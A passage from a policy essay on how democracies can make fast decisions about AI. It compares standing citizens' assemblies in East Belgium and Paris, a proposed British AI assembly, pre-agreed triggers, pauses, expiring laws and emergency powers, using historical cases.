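| Whether pupils may use AI for homework | Habits and contracts, which build up slowly | Yes |
| Offering a model through the company's own servers | Harm that users do before the company withdraws it | Sometimes, if the safeguards are good |
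| Publishing a model for anyone to download | Nobody can recall the copies | No, unless the release waits too |
| Approving a data centre | The developer's legal rights | Only before the permit |

None of the eight models in TecAdmin's November list can be downloaded, so their makers could still withdraw them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page records that customers temporarily lost access to Fable 5.

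Governments can reduce the delay by keeping a permanent assembly or by having citizens settle questions in advance. They can also pause the technology, or act quickly under laws that expire. Each of these options has a drawback.

### Standing assemblies in East Belgium and Paris

A standing assembly doesn't need a new mandate for each subject. East Belgium created such a system by law in 2019. A council of 24 citizens, all former assembly members, chooses a topic and calls a new assembly of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. After each assembly, eight new members replace the eight who have served longest on the council, according to Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution*. The assembly writes its own question and picks the experts it hears. Its recommendations are not binding, but Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) notes that parliament must debate them twice within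 a year. *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies* (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, 2024) explains that politicians must either carry them out or formally justify not doing so.

Politicians have gained slightly more control over the agenda. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a topic from the public originally needed 100 signatures. Few reached that number, so parliament dropped the rule. Parliament also required the council to take at least one topic from the committee in which all the parties plan parliament's work. This helps citizens advise on decisions that parliament is about to make, but it also lets politicians keep them busy with safe subjects. Staff couldn't keep up with up to three assemblies a year, so the region now plans about one.

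The assemblies have had real but modest results. Carnegie UK credits them with easier access to low-income housing and new funding to attract people into nursing. In 2022, one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group wanted a total ban, which took effect in 2025. Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* reports that the government had carried out only some of the housing proposals by February 2026 and had published no breakdown.

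Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents since 2021. All its members are now replaced about once a year, and since 2023 it has included 15 people from outside the European Union and five aged 16 or 17, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*. Members can choose subjects or receive them from the city's executive, and once a year they can submit a bill of their own to the city council. The first three groups produced five resolutions and two bills, according to Ville de Paris' *Création d’Assemblées citoyennes d’arrondissement* (2025).

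The second group started in July 2023, and a year later the council adopted the group's resolution on garden streets and its bill on homelessness. Members and officials had cut the bill from 43 recommendations to 20 by asking what was possible and how soon, as DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes. Ville de Paris' follow-up report, *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), shows mixed progress after another year. Every district had a committee on homelessness. The members had asked for at least 3,000 new shelter places, but the city listed new sites without giving a total. They had also wanted 100 garden streets by the end of the council's term, but the city named seven examples.

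The Paris design would probably handle an urgent question about AI faster, because its 100 members are already in place, while East Belgium has to recruit a new assembly for each topic. But the Paris members may be busy with something else, and lobbyists have a year to get to know them. Both systems need permanent staff and a budget. Neither has yet dealt with powerful AI, though one East Belgian assembly discussed digital skills.

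### A body in law and a body that others rely on

Political scientists distinguish between institutionalisation and embeddedness. Institutionalisation means the laws, budgets and staff that establish a body. Embeddedness means that other institutions use the body's work and expect the body to continue, so it would be hard to abolish. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assembly becomes permanent only with both a legal basis and a change in norms.

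Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review still exists in law, but the state has not held one regularly for years. No law requires Ireland to hold citizens' assemblies, but politicians there have come to expect them on difficult subjects. Even so, the government has not yet agreed to hold one on AI.

East Belgium has some of both. Its law makes the assemblies compulsory, and Velghe and colleagues found that ministers meet council members more often than the law requires and that the council's representatives sit in on committee meetings. The assemblies continued after an election changed the government, whereas in Madrid a new city government abolished a similar body. Mehr Demokratie counts 56 bodies or regular processes worldwide that make substantial use of lotteries, but some depend on a budget that officials decide each year.

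Researchers don't yet know how often a legal basis leads other institutions to rely on an assembly, because most of the evidence is descriptive and comes from Europe. A body can also last because it never threatens anybody, so a standing assembly on AI wouldn't really be tested until it told a government to stop something the government wanted.

### The Edinburgh proposal

The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommends that the British government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The proposal came from the University of Edinburgh's stakeholder assembly of 26 March 2026, whose participants mostly represented government, health care, finance, universities and civic groups. They worked at 13 tables, each with a different prompt, and each table proposed three actions. Several tables independently asked for a standing assembly.

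The university then wrote the report, and it says the recommendations are its own, "shaped by" the discussions. The university also names itself as the assembly's institutional partner. It has relevant experience, but a government that liked the idea should let other organisations compete for the role. The report leaves open the assembly's size, its budget and who would have to respond to it.

People in organised deliberations quite often recommend more deliberation. The third Paris group proposed assemblies for the city's districts, and 300 people who discussed how Europe could manage crises more democratically called for a permanent European assembly, according to European Alternatives, a campaign group that supports the idea. Demand among other people is harder to judge. The University of Edinburgh cites a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input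 into government decisions about AI. But the petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed that September with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament. Its demand that the government enact every recommendation may have put some people off.

### Settling the question before the event

Citizens can decide what should happen if a certain event occurs, so that officials can act the day it does. AI companies already use such triggers. According to AI Central's *Convergent Evolution*, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking functions to vetted security researchers because it judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided that the model had crossed it and chose the response. A citizens' assembly could instead set the threshold and the response in advance, and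 an independent tester could decide whether a model had crossed it.

People have discussed emergency decisions in advance. Between 2012 and 2014, Lee Daugherty Biddison and colleagues held forums across Maryland on who should get a ventilator if a pandemic left too few. In 2019, a year before Covid-19 made the question urgent, they published a proposed framework for the state that used the results.

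A trigger can measure the wrong thing. In 2017 the World Bank launched pandemic insurance that would pay poor countries when an outbreak met fixed conditions. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because too few of them died in a second country. For Covid-19 it paid about $196 million, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. An AI trigger could fail in the same way if it names a test that soon becomes outdated, or if a company avoids setting it off by not running the test. Officials need a way to act when the danger is plain but the conditions aren't met, and the public needs a fixed date for revising those conditions.

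### Pausing

A pause is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the risk. Otherwise, society loses the benefits of the model for those months and then faces the same danger. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a month but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster with losses of 2,000. The expected loss is 100, and a six-month pause would forgo benefits worth 60. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if the work done in those months removes more than 60 per cent of the risk.

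Cambridge, Massachusetts, used its time well. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to pause their riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The city appointed a board of residents, mostly non-scientists, who listened to researchers on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council made these law the next month. The council had planned a three-month pause, but it lasted seven months. It doesn't seem to have done lasting harm, since Cambridge later became a leading centre for biotechnology.

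Pauses often last longer than planned. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but it lasted a year. A pause needs someone who can enforce it. Cambridge had influence over two universities in its city, and a town can pause data centres because it controls its land. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company did.

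### Laws that expire

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires somebody to look at the law again. Both let a government act before it knows enough and correct its mistakes later.

Expiry dates don't always limit emergency powers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 worked better. Its temporary powers had a two-year limit, the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them, and most had lapsed by March 2022. But the expiry clause didn't cover the most important restrictions, the lockdowns, which ministers imposed mainly under an older law and often before parliament had voted.

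Each renewal also reopens the argument, which makes the rules less predictable for companies and favours whichever side can afford to keep lobbying. The effect of a law's expiry matters as much as its date. If lawmakers do nothing when a law on safety testing expires, AI companies no longer have to meet its requirements, whereas if a federal ban on state AI laws expires, states can regulate AI again. People who want a safety law to last could ask for a compulsory review instead of an expiry date, with a citizens' panel questioning the officials who enforce the law. The technical thresholds in such a law might need checking every year, but the public's view of how much risk is acceptable probably changes more slowly.

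### When waiting does harm

Waiting for citizens to deliberate would make some decisions worse. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. If regulators had delayed approval even briefly to wait for a citizens' assembly, many more people would have died. AI could create similar cases, such as when a model finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do. Experts and officials should make these decisions under rules that the public has had some chance to influence.

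But giving power to the executive doesn't guarantee speed. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry reported in 2025 that locking down one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Ministers already had the legal power to do so. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. Those countries may differ in other ways, so the extra power may not have caused the deaths, but the result casts some doubt on the view that emergencies always call for a more powerful executive.

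Emergency powers can also last long after the emergency ends. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, the British parliament passed a law against terrorism with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament repeatedly renewed or replaced the law until a permanent one took effect in 2001.

The financial crisis of 2008 suggests that a short delay can do more good than harm. On 20 September the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks, in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House of Representatives voted down a revised bill on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Four days later Congress passed a version that released the money in stages and created two bodies to oversee it. The Treasury's power to make new commitments ended in October 2010. Congress added these limits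 in only two weeks, but its members were already in office, whereas the members of a new citizens' assembly would first have to be selected.

These cases are only indirect evidence, because no citizens' assembly made the urgent decision in any of them. They fit best with letting officials act first, for a limited time. For AI, a regulator could be allowed to halt a release for 60 days, after which the company could go ahead unless the legislature extended the halt. A standing panel could spend those days hearing evidence and advising legislators. A mistaken halt would be expensive, though, since 60 days is most of the time between OpenAI's last two flagship models.
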